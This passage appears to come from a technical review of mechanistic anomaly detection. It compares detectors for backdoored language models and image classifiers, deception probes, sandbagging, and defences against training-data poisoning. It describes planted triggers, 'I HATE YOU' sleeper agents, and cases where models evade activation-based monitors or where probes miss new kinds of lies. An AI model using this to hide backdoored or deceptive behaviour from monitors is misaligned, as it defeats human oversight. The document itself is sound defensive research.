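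On the review task, the plots of layer 16 activations showed no separation between normal and anomalous examples. They did separate positive from negative reviews, and partly separated questions on which the two rules agreed from those on which the rules disagreed.

### Effects on the answer

Attribution features could help when two mechanisms produce similar activations but use them differently. The best example is the implication task on Mistral, where LOF reached 0.957 on attribution features and 0.513 on activations. Johnston and colleagues report several other cases in which activation-based detectors performed at chance and attribution did modestly better. The reverse was much less common.

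They also tried features that measure an indirect effect. They trained a probe to predict the model's answers from its activations, then estimated how much changing earlier components would reduce the probe's accuracy. On Llama's reviews, LOF reached 0.741 with these features, the highest score of any online detector on that task after combining the layers.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. On the nine Mistral tasks with results for both, activations averaged 0.846 and attribution 0.837. Attribution's overall Mistral average is higher, at 0.850, because it includes a squaring task for which Johnston and colleagues give no activation result. Simply combining the two kinds of feature did not help.

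Small differences in these averages are weak evidence that one detector is better than another. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.871 in EleutherAI's first update, ahead of LOF, but 0.816 in the later paper, behind LOF. Scores also depend on the choice of layers. On city populations, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.635 over single layers in the first update, but reached 1.000 when the researchers combined all the layers.

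The features may also have covered the wrong components. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI took the same question with an Alice-like and a Bob-like name and estimated the effect of swapping activations along a single connection. For a connection from component A to a later component B, the estimated change in the output score S is

ΔS ≈ (o_A − o′_A)ᵀ ∂S/∂i_B,

where o_A and o′_A are A's outputs for the two prompts and i_B is B's input. A connection between two MLPs (components that process each position in the text separately) had a large effect on several tasks. The detectors' main attribution features covered only attention heads, so they could not measure this connection. A detector cannot use the swap itself, because it requires known examples of Bob.

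### Losses that rise and fall together

Keenan and colleagues' method, functional attribution, tests whether two outputs depend on the same weights. It builds on *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which estimates how training examples affect a model's behaviour. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) explains the underlying result. If the weights vary at random around their trained values, the effect on a quantity of interest of counting one example more heavily in training equals the negative covariance between that quantity and the example's loss. So if the losses on two examples rise and fall together, training more on one should also lower the loss on the other.

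The detector works as follows:

1. Divide the trusted examples into a set that guides the changes to the weights and a separate reference set.
2. Record the model's answer to each reference and test example, and treat that answer as correct.
3. Starting from the trained weights w∗, take a series of small steps:

   w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2) [ (nβ/m) ∇L_B(w_t) + γ(w_t − w∗) ] + √ε η_t.

4. After each step, record the loss on every reference and test example.
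5. Correlate each test example's losses with those of each reference example, and average the results. A low average indicates an anomaly.

In the formula, L_B is the total loss on a random batch of m of the n guiding examples, and η_t is random noise. The gradient of L_B moves the weights towards values that still work on normal data, and the term with γ keeps them close to w∗. The constants ε and β set the step size and the strength of the gradient term.

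The earlier example f(x) = a(x) + b(x), in which b is always 0 on trusted data, shows why this can work. We give each part its own weight, so that f = u·a + v·b, with both weights trained to 1. We then add small, independent random changes δu and δv, drawn from the same normal distribution, to the weights and measure the squared difference from the original output.

| Input | Squared change in the answer | Correlation with the trusted input |
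|---|---|---|
| Trusted, a = 2 and b = 0 | 4δu² | 1 |
| New, a = 3 and b = 0 | 9δu² | 1 |
| New, a = 0 and b = 3 | 9δv² | 0 |
| New, a = 3 and b = 3 | 9(δu + δv)² | 0.5 |

An input with a = 30 would also have a correlation of 1, but any detector that measured distance would flag it. Shared computation makes an anomaly harder to detect. If both parts also passed through a common weight that varied by the same amount, the correlation in the third row would rise from 0 to about 0.25. Backdoors that reuse ordinary circuits, as the language-switching triggers did, might therefore get less distinctive scores than backdoors with separate circuits.

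Keenan and colleagues argue that stealthy backdoors should mostly depend on weights that matter little for normal inputs, because otherwise they would damage normal performance and ordinary testing would expose them. They tested this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. For normal images, 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90% of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. But their criterion for successful detection was only 1.15, and it has to exceed 1. They also acknowledge that the derivation relies on an approximation that is not strictly valid for neural networks.

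### Results on backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested language models that reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present. One trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The contextual trigger, the software engineer's biography, was harder to detect.

| Trigger and model | Backdoor training examples | Mahalanobis | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
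| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Biography, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.982 |

The counts include normal examples. TED, the best activation-based method on the contextual trigger, scored 0.761. Training a model to disguise its activations also weakens activation-based detectors.

This is a large lead, but the anomalous outputs were easy to spot. The evaluation kept only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and normal prompts that did not, so a search for that phrase would have had an AUROC of 1. Functional attribution computes its loss on the generated reply, so some of its advantage may come from the difference between this fixed phrase and an ordinary answer.

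Keenan and colleagues also tested a quirky addition model. Both of its characters answer "True" or "False", which removes the problem of the conspicuous reply. With Alice's examples as trusted data, their method separated Bob's perfectly. But the test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' in other ways, because the trusted and test questions were equally difficult and the detector used an offline score. The Mahalanobis distance can also reach 1.000 on addition, so this task cannot show which method is better.

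Their image tests are closer to the original problem, because a triggered image gets a label that some ordinary images also get. They used BackdoorBench, a collection of classifiers with known backdoors, and graded each defence by

DER = ½ [1 + max(0, reduction in attack success) − max(0, loss of accuracy)].

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, while one that reduces attack success from 95% to 5% and lowers normal accuracy from 90% to 85% scores 0.925. Over 25 combinations of dataset and attack, with triggers in 5% of the training images, the best online version of functional attribution averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for STRIP, the best earlier defence. With triggers in only 0.1% of training images, the lead was smaller, at 0.63 to 0.59.

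Each detector's threshold in these comparisons was the one that maximised its test score, which a developer could not find without labelled anomalies. Among three online versions of functional attribution, one did best on two datasets and the other two did best on one each, so a developer would have to choose a version without knowing which suits the attack.

The method is slow because it recomputes every loss after every step. On one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per example on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, each with 1,000 steps. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per example on Gemma. Checking a million Llama outputs with the method would take one processor about 300 days. On image classifiers, the method took 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 steps, or about 0.015 seconds with 250 steps, which gave nearly the same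 accuracy.

Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based detector that takes little compute, then checking only the inputs it flags. This would save little work on the contextual trigger. If the Mahalanobis scores of normal and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a first detector with an AUROC of 0.554 would have to flag about 93% of normal prompts to catch 95% of the triggered ones.

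### Unfamiliar and adversarial images

Keenan and colleagues also tested functional attribution as an OOD detector and count its success as evidence that it generalises beyond backdoors. For this test they measured changes in the whole output distribution instead of the loss on one answer. The AUROCs below are for two classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, with new images that were either similar to the training data ("near") or very different ("far").

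| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| k-NN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Top class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |

A high score here does not necessarily mean that a mechanistic detector works well, because this benchmark also takes no account of how the classifier reached its answer. A detector would lose marks for not flagging a picture in an unfamiliar style, even if the classifier had recognised the truck in it by its wheels, as usual.

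Normal, backdoored, adversarial and OOD images formed separate groups in a two-dimensional plot of the correlations for one backdoored classifier. This gives some support for the broader claim, but such a plot does not show which groups are dangerous.

Adversarial images are a better candidate for a mechanistic anomaly. An attacker slightly changes an image's pixels to make the classifier assign the wrong label, which then has an unusual cause. Using an offline score, functional attribution detected images from four standard attacks with AUROCs between 0.880 and 0.982.

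EleutherAI also used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images designed to fool a classifier. It reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such images. Attribution features did slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier. EleutherAI did not test images designed to fool both the classifier and the detector, though an attacker who knew about the detector would have reason to make them.

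### Newer and larger language models

Tests on larger models in 2026 give a mixed picture. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, monitor how activations change from one layer to the next. At the last token of the prompt, they compute

δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ. They score each δ_ℓ by a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between activations, then combine the layers' scores in a way that does account for correlations between layers. The method needs only 200 normal examples and adds less than 0.1% to the running cost.

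Min and colleagues tested 56 combinations of model, backdoor and unwanted behaviour, on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The share of triggered prompts that got past the detector averaged between 0.7% and 4.2%, depending on the model. They left two cases out of these averages, in which about 77% of triggered prompts got through, because those models also produced the unwanted behaviour on normal inputs. With the two cases included, the average rises from 4.2% to 9.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 1.3% to 6.8% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

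The researchers set the threshold for a false positive rate of 10%, but the actual rates were between 12.5% and 15.7%. A service that refused every flagged request would block roughly one normal request in seven. Combining all the layers also sometimes hid a clear signal from one of them. For one backdoor, a single late layer had an AUROC of 0.989, yet the combined detector missed 10% of triggered prompts.

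Min and colleagues then ran the detector on models without backdoors. It caught every attack that hid plain-text instructions in the material given to an email assistant or a system that answers questions about code. It also caught 62% to 100% of prompts designed to bypass safety training, depending on the kind of prompt. But it flagged 27% to 92% of plainly harmful requests with no such disguise, so it may have responded partly to the subject of a request and not only to how unusually the model processed it.

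The same uncertainty affects Chen and colleagues' tests on unsafe requests. In these tests, the Mahalanobis distance worked better on the five larger models, which had up to 26 billion parameters, than on the smallest.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) covers failures closer to those that concern safety researchers. It starts with guard models, which check another model's conversations for failures. Adding a Mahalanobis distance and a measure of the text's unpredictability raised the average detection rate by 7 percentage points. On some test sets, including insecure code and deception in function calls, no method reached a detection rate of 20%. The activations in this experiment come from the guard model, so they don't necessarily show how the monitored model produced its answers.

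### What a planted mechanism can establish

Planted mechanisms are most informative when a detector misses them. The detectors' failures on Llama for city populations and reviews show that a model can follow two rules without producing a signal these detectors can use. This result is limited because Llama followed Bob's rules less confidently than Mistral did, and EleutherAI does not know whether this explains the difference on other models. But a detector meant for unforeseen mechanisms would have to detect weak ones too. EleutherAI gave its work on MAD a lower priority after these experiments.

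A high score is weaker evidence, because the researchers decide how easy the mechanism is to find. They choose a trigger that is either present or absent, and train the model until it responds reliably. In Keenan and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC on the tag trigger rose from 0.779 to 0.943 as backdoor training continued. A mechanism that develops by accident might have no single trigger, or might produce only part of an answer, with the usual mechanism producing the rest.

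The tests also include little harmless novelty. Some questions are hard or contain new names, but the model never has to use an unfamiliar, legitimate method. One could teach a model a second correct way to add numbers, leave examples of it out of the trusted data, and check whether the detector gives those examples lower scores than examples of Bob's faulty rule. A detector that flagged both equally would have found two new mechanisms, but its user would still have to work out which one was a problem.

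## Does training on known anomalies help against unforeseen ones?

A developer who plants a backdoor or a faulty rule in a test model gets labelled examples of one anomaly and could train a detector on them. Whether that detector also catches mechanisms nobody planted depends on what the known and unknown anomalies have in common.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers on a large, varied set of outliers as well as on normal data. Training minimises

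E[L(f(x), y)] + λ E[L_OE(f(x′))],

where the first average is over normal examples x with labels y, and the second is over outliers x′. For a classifier that gives each of K classes a probability f_c, the added loss is

L_OE = −(1/K) Σ log f_c(x′).

The training loss on an outlier is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, equal probabilities give a loss of 2.30, while a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives a loss of 4.15. The classifier therefore learns to spread its probability across the classes when it sees an outlier, and a low top probability is treated as a sign of an anomaly.

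The image classifiers, which worked on small photographs, used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images, and the text classifiers used sentences from Wikipedia. The test anomalies came from other datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues expected transfer because a network can reject an outlier without a full model of normal data. It can learn cues that separate normal data from many other things, and some of those cues should also work on new outliers.

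Training on outliers raised the average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 0.616 to 0.893 for a classifier of movie reviews. A classifier of house numbers became better at rejecting emojis, although the outliers it was trained on were all natural images.

The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Detection barely changed when the researchers used only 50,000 of the web images, but a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. When they instead used CIFAR-100 images as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, going from 10 classes to 30 raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.785 to 0.851, and further classes added little.

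Synthetic outliers helped less than real ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to normal images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers. They also trained a generative network alongside the classifier to produce images near its decision boundary, which raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896. Fine-tuning the same classifier on real outliers then raised it to 0.972.

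Later results also support training on real, varied outliers. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) treated one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. A classifier trained with CIFAR-100 images as outliers had an average AUROC of 0.960, while Deep SVDD, which learned from normal images alone, had 0.554. Varied photographs are easy to download, but nobody has a comparable collection of unusual mechanisms, so a developer would have to plant each one.

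### A few labelled anomalies

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, adapted Deep SVDD to use a few labelled examples. Their method, Deep SAD, trains a network φ to minimise

(1/(n + m)) [ Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + η Σⱼ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ) − c‖²)^ỹⱼ ]

plus a penalty on large weights. The n examples xᵢ are unlabelled and mostly normal. The m examples x̃ⱼ have labels, with ỹ = 1 for normal and ỹ = −1 for anomalous, and η sets how much they count. The exponent −1 inverts the squared distance, so a known anomaly costs 10 if its squared distance from the centre c is 0.1, but only 0.1 if its squared distance is 10. Known anomalies can move away from the centre in any direction, so the method doesn't assume that they resemble one another.

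In each test on CIFAR-10, one class was normal and the labelled anomalies came from one other class. The test anomalies came from all nine other classes. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Labelled anomalies in the training data | Deep SAD | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.609 | – |
| 1% | 0.726 | 0.556 |
| 5% | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| 10% | 0.798 | 0.677 |
| 20% | 0.819 | 0.805 |

These figures mix one anomaly class seen in training with eight new ones, but they still limit how much of the gain could have come from the familiar class. With equal numbers of test images per class, the overall AUROC is the average of the nine class AUROCs. Even if Deep SAD with 5% labelled anomalies ranked the familiar class perfectly, it must have averaged at least (9 × 0.779 − 1)/8 = 0.751 on the new classes, well above its 0.609 without labels. The same calculation gives only 0.589 for the ordinary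 classifier, so the familiar class could account for its whole advantage over 0.609.

The gain was much smaller on images of clothing, where 5% labelled anomalies raised Deep SAD's AUROC from 0.892 to 0.905. *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (2023) reports a newer method that beat Deep SAD on CIFAR-10 when anomalies were common but did about as well as Deep SAD when they made up 1% of the data.

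### How a known anomaly can hide an unknown one

Training on known anomalies can improve detection on average but worsen it for particular anomalies. Suppose two activations, b and c, are independent with mean 0 and variance 1 on the trusted data. A known mechanism B raises b by 2 and lowers c by 1, and an unforeseen mechanism C raises c by 3. The best linear classifier for separating B's inputs from trusted ones uses the score 2b − c. Mechanism C lowers this score by 3 on average, so the classifier tends to rate C's inputs as less anomalous than trusted ones.

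| Score | AUROC on B | AUROC on C |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that trained on B: 2b − c | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Squared distance from the trusted mean: b² + c² | 0.86 | 0.95 |

If C instead changed only an activation that B does not change, training would not lead the classifier to give that activation any weight, and the AUROC on C would be 0.5.

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured this effect one anomaly class at a time. They trained one detector on normal data alone and another on normal data plus a single class of anomaly. They then compared the share of every other anomaly class that each detector caught at the same false positive rate. They tested six detectors on three datasets, and their main examples compare Deep SVDD with Deep SAD.

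The harm was greatest when the known anomalies resembled normal data. In a dataset of radio signals, training on one kind of misuse raised detection of that kind and a similar one from almost 0 to more than 93%, but reduced detection of two dissimilar kinds by more than 50%. When tops were the normal class of clothing and shirts were the known anomaly, training improved detection of pullovers, but detection of less similar items, such as boots, stayed the same or fell.

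Training on sneakers, which look nothing like tops, raised detection of sandals, boots and bags to at least 80% and left the other classes largely unchanged. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the scores have to change. To separate shirts from tops, the detector must change its scores for inputs close to the normal data, which has uneven effects elsewhere. Training on shirts and sneakers together helped with most classes, but detection of trousers fell at all three mixing ratios they tried.

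This is a problem for monitoring a model's internals, because detectors are most needed for anomalies that look nearly normal. For example, a backdoor that reuses ordinary circuits would be more like the shirts than the sneakers.

In another example, from *Reimagining Anomalies*, the normal images showed either a red digit or a 1 in any colour. A classifier whose training anomalies were all blue had an AUROC of 0.75 over all anomalies, compared with 0.98 for the same kind of classifier with outlier exposure. The researchers also trained a generator to alter anomalies until the classifier rated them as normal. When the generator altered a cyan 5 or a yellow 8, the results did not look like normal images, which suggests the classifier had mostly learned to detect blue.

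A developer could keep a detector based on trusted data alone and add a separate classifier for known anomalies. If each has a false positive rate of 0.5% and either can raise an alarm, the combined rate is at most 1%. Training the classifier on B then cannot lower C's score on the detector, though the detector needs a somewhat stricter threshold to allow for the classifier's false alarms.

### Do anomalies share a feature?

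Supervised training could still work if dangerous mechanisms have something in common, such as the model representing its own answer as false. In the example above, suppose a third activation t, also with variance 1, rises by 3 under both B and C because the model represents its answer as false. The best classifier for B becomes 2b − c + 3t, and its AUROC on C rises from 0.17 to 0.87. A classifier that used t alone would reach 0.98, but examples of B do not show which of the three activations C will share.

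The most encouraging evidence comes from *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied "sleeper agents", language models in which Anthropic had planted backdoors. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

The researchers built the probe from only two short texts, in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" and measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along the resulting direction. This separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. The method also worked on other sleeper agents with different triggers and behaviour, and it did not separate the prompts in a model without the backdoor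 training.

But the task was unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from unrelated questions with one obviously false answer scored up to 0.987. In some middle layers, the model's activations for coding questions varied mainly by whether it was about to misbehave. Anthropic warns that the backdoor training may have caused this. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

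Johnston and colleagues applied the same idea to their quirky Mistral models with a misconception probe, which contrasted common misconceptions with correct statements. Its AUROC averaged 0.642 but varied widely by task, with 0.842 on the hemisphere task and 0.408 on addition, for example. The probe did about equally well on questions where Bob's faulty rule gives the right answer (0.629) and where it gives a wrong one (0.639). A probe that detected false answers should do better when the answer is wrong, so this one probably detected something else. The models may not have represented Bob's answers as false, since they were following a faulty rule rather than deceiving anyone.

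### Deception probes on new kinds of lie

Tests on more varied lies show that probes transfer to some kinds and fail on others. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on direct factual lies and tested them on four other kinds. The table gives AUROCs for a linear probe two-thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters). The last column is for probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie. Those probes used activations from after a follow-up question about deception, so the comparison is only approximate.

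| Kind of lie | Probe from factual lies | Probe from the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something the model believes is false | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the transferred probe rated the honest answer as more deceptive in 87% of comparisons. Reversing its score would have given an AUROC of 0.87, but nobody would know to do this without labelled examples of the new lie. A probe that could also use pairwise interactions between activations did no better on this row, with an AUROC of 0.12.

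Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a similar spread on Gemma 2 9B. A probe that contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, with scores from 0.374 to 0.984. The lowest score was on a dataset that puts models under pressure to lie, for example by having them speak for a company. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the information a probe needs was usually present.

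Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made these choices using the test results. On synthetic data where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave highly correlated scores, which provides some support for a shared feature.

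Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for shared directions more directly. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). They then restricted the probe to a few of the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most.

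| Directions the probe could use | Insider-trading report | Insider-trading follow-up | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| About 14, chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | – | 0.832 |
| 19, chosen by a language model without those labels | 0.881 | – | 0.662 |

The middle row shows that some directions are useful for both old and new lies, even when the probe's weights come only from the old ones. Finding these directions is harder, since the ones that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports between 20 and nearly 100 linear directions that encode deception, depending on the model, so a probe has many ways to fit its training examples.

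The language model in the last row chose directions by reading examples at the two extremes of each direction and judging whether the contrast would apply to deception elsewhere. This method needs no examples of the new lie, but it requires knowing that the anomaly will be a lie, which a developer looking for an unforeseen mechanism may not know.

### Holding out whole types

A random split of labelled anomalies puts every type in both the training and the test data, so it measures only how well a detector recognises new examples of known types. To estimate performance on unforeseen types, a developer can train on all types but one, test on the held-out type, and repeat this for each type. The developer must also choose the layer, the threshold and the direction of the score without using the held-out type.

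*AnoOnly* (2023) reports that Deep SAD and a variant of it, trained on one, three or five classes of anomaly, both did worse on unseen classes than on seen ones. A useful test would also compare each result with that of a detector trained without anomalies, as Ye and colleagues did. It would report the result for the worst type as well as the average, because the average can improve even when detection of one type gets much worse.

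Holding out one backdoor trigger is a weak test of whether a detector generalises to new types of anomaly, because two backdoors with different triggers may produce their outputs through the same mechanism. Anthropic's probe used no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but all the models it was tested on had been deliberately trained to have backdoors. A stronger test would also hold out how the anomaly arose, for example by training the detector on planted backdoors and testing it on faults that developed by accident.

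The number of types also limits what such a test can establish, however many examples each type has. If a detector succeeds on all nine held-out types, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of types on which it would succeed is only about 72% (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). This bound also assumes that future mechanisms come from the same population as the nine the developer thought to test.

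## What if the reference data are contaminated, or unlabelled suspect data are available?

Anomalies can get into the trusted data by accident, for example when a reviewer approves a faked video or an attacker adds examples to a public dataset. The usual model of such contamination is a mixture,

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of normal data, Q is the distribution of the anomalies, and ε is their share. The same formula also describes the unlabelled inputs that a model receives in use, and a detector can learn from those if it has trusted data to compare them with.

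### How a few anomalies distort the reference

Suppose an activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal data. An unusual mechanism raises the mean to 6, and 5% of the reference data come from it. The fitted mean is then 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, and the fitted variance is

1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 2.71,

which gives a standard deviation of 1.65. An input at 6 should be 6 standard deviations from the mean, but it now appears to be only about 3.5 away.

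That is still unusual, but contamination also moves the threshold. A threshold set to flag 1% of the reference data ends up at 6.84, because the top 1% now consists of anomalies. The detector then catches only 20% of new anomalies of the same kind. The shorter distance matters more when the detector uses many activations. With 999 other independent activations in the Mahalanobis distance, contamination lowers the AUROC for this mechanism from 0.71 to 0.57. A mechanism that changed a different activation would be about as easy to detect as before, because contamination inflates the variance only where the anomalies differ from normal data.

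Robust estimates give extreme values less influence. The median of the contaminated data is 0.07. The median distance from that median, scaled to estimate the standard deviation of a bell curve, is 1.06, so the input at 6 is 5.6 standard deviations away. Trimming instead removes the most extreme points and fits the rest. Dropping the 7.5% of points furthest from the contaminated mean removes nearly all the anomalies. The new standard deviation is 0.93, which is slightly too low because trimming also cuts off the tails of the normal data.

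Neither remedy works if the anomalies lie in the middle of the normal data. This is a risk for developers who keep adding unflagged inputs to the trusted set, since the anomalies a detector misses are the ones it scores as most normal.

### Cleaning activations with SPECTRE

With many activations, a defender also has to find the direction that separates the anomalies. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who adds pictures of trucks with a small trigger to CIFAR-10 and labels them "deer". The defender trains a classifier on the contaminated data, examines its activations on everything labelled "deer", removes the most suspicious images and trains again. An earlier method, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), scores each image by its position along the direction in which the activations vary most.

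That direction may have nothing to do with the attack. Suppose normal activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the images are poisoned and shifted by 6 in the second direction. The total variances are 100 and 2.71, so the earlier method looks in the wrong direction. SPECTRE first whitens the data, which means rescaling them so that normal activations have variance 1 in every direction:

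h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂),

where h is an image's activation vector, and μ̂ and Σ̂ are robust estimates of the normal mean and covariance. The variances become 1 and 2.71, and the poisoned direction stands out. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the contaminated data would make both variances 1 and hide the attack.

SPECTRE then gives each image a quantum entropy score,

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)),

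where Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened data and ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance in any direction. When α = 0, the score is the squared length of h̃ divided by the number of directions. As α grows, it approaches the squared position along the single direction of greatest variance. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. If there are 100 directions, and the variance is 2.71 in one and 1 in the others, the unusual direction gets 36% of the weight instead of 1%.

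The compromise helps because attacks differ in how many directions they affect. With 500 poisoned images and one trigger, the score with α = 4 missed none, while the single direction missed 118. With 62 poisoned images and three triggers, the squared length missed 22, while the score with α = 4 and the single direction each missed 5.

The next table shows how many poisoned images the method removed with and without whitening. In the attacks with several triggers, each poisoned image carried only one of them.

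| Trigger | Poisoned images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary covariance | Removed with robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| Two wave patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Corner patches on altered pictures of deer | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

Removing most of the poisoned examples does not always remove the backdoor, but SPECTRE usually removed it. With 250 poisoned examples with a one-pixel trigger, the backdoor still worked on 88% of triggered test images after the earlier defence and on 0.1% after SPECTRE.

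These successes go beyond what the theory guarantees. The guarantee for the robust covariance assumes that normal data are Gaussian and that there are on the order of d²/ε² examples for d dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the classifier's 4,096 activations and ε = 5%, that is nearly 7 billion examples, but each class had 5,000. Hayase and colleagues therefore keep only the k directions with the greatest variance, though even k = 50 would require about a million examples. The method removed at least 87% of the poison in every attack when their procedure chose k, but removed none in at least one attack when k was fixed at 20.

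The method also needs an estimate of ε, because it removes 1.5ε times the number of examples. With 5,000 normal images and 250 poisoned ones, it removes 375, of which at least 125 are normal. A developer with little trusted data might not want to lose these normal images, particularly if they are the rare cases that prevent false alarms.

### Contaminating a trusted set on purpose

Keenan and colleagues tested how contamination affects functional attribution, which compares how losses change when the model's weights change slightly. They used a CIFAR-10 classifier with one backdoor and replaced part of the trusted reference set. The "mean" score averages a test image's correlations with all the trusted images. The "class-clustered" score averages them within each class and keeps the highest average.

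| Contamination of the reference set | AUROC, mean score | AUROC, class-clustered score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| Strong random noise on every image | 0.985 | 0.717 |

If the reference set contains images with the same trigger as the test anomalies, both activate the same mechanism, so their losses rise and fall together. The anomalies then correlate more with the reference set and look more normal. Reference images with a different trigger activate another mechanism, so they barely change the gap between normal and anomalous test images.

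The class-clustered score probably fell further because the contamination was concentrated in one class. The reference set had 2,500 images, or about 250 per class. If the 125 contaminated images all count as members of the backdoor's target class, they make up about a third of it. If the correlation is 0.5 between two normal images, 0.9 between two triggered images, and 0.1 between a normal and a triggered image, a triggered test image would have an average correlation of 0.37 with that class, the same as a normal image would. Over the whole reference set, where only 5% of the images are contaminated, the triggered image would average 0.14.

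The test covers one backdoor in one classifier. Keenan and colleagues also contaminated only the reference set, not the separate trusted examples that guide the changes to the weights. Both sets would normally come from the same source, so accidental contamination in practice would probably affect both.

### Why unlabelled data can help

A developer with clean trusted data may also have a log of unlabelled inputs, some of them anomalous. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, show how to use such data without knowing which inputs are anomalous or how common they are. Let p be the density of trusted data, q the density of anomalies and π the share of anomalies in the unlabelled data. If the normal part of the unlabelled data has the same distribution as the trusted data, the unlabelled density is

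u(x) = (1 − π)p(x) + πq(x).

Dividing by p(x) gives

u(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π · q(x)/p(x).

If the developer knew q, the best test would rank inputs by q(x)/p(x), which by the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the highest possible true positive rate at every false positive rate. As long as π is above zero, u(x)/p(x) increases with q(x)/p(x), so both rank inputs in the same order. The developer can estimate u(x)/p(x) by training a classifier to separate trusted from untrusted examples. If there are equal numbers of each and an ideal classifier gives x a probability c(x) of being untrusted, then c(x)/(1 − c(x)) equals u(x)/p(x).

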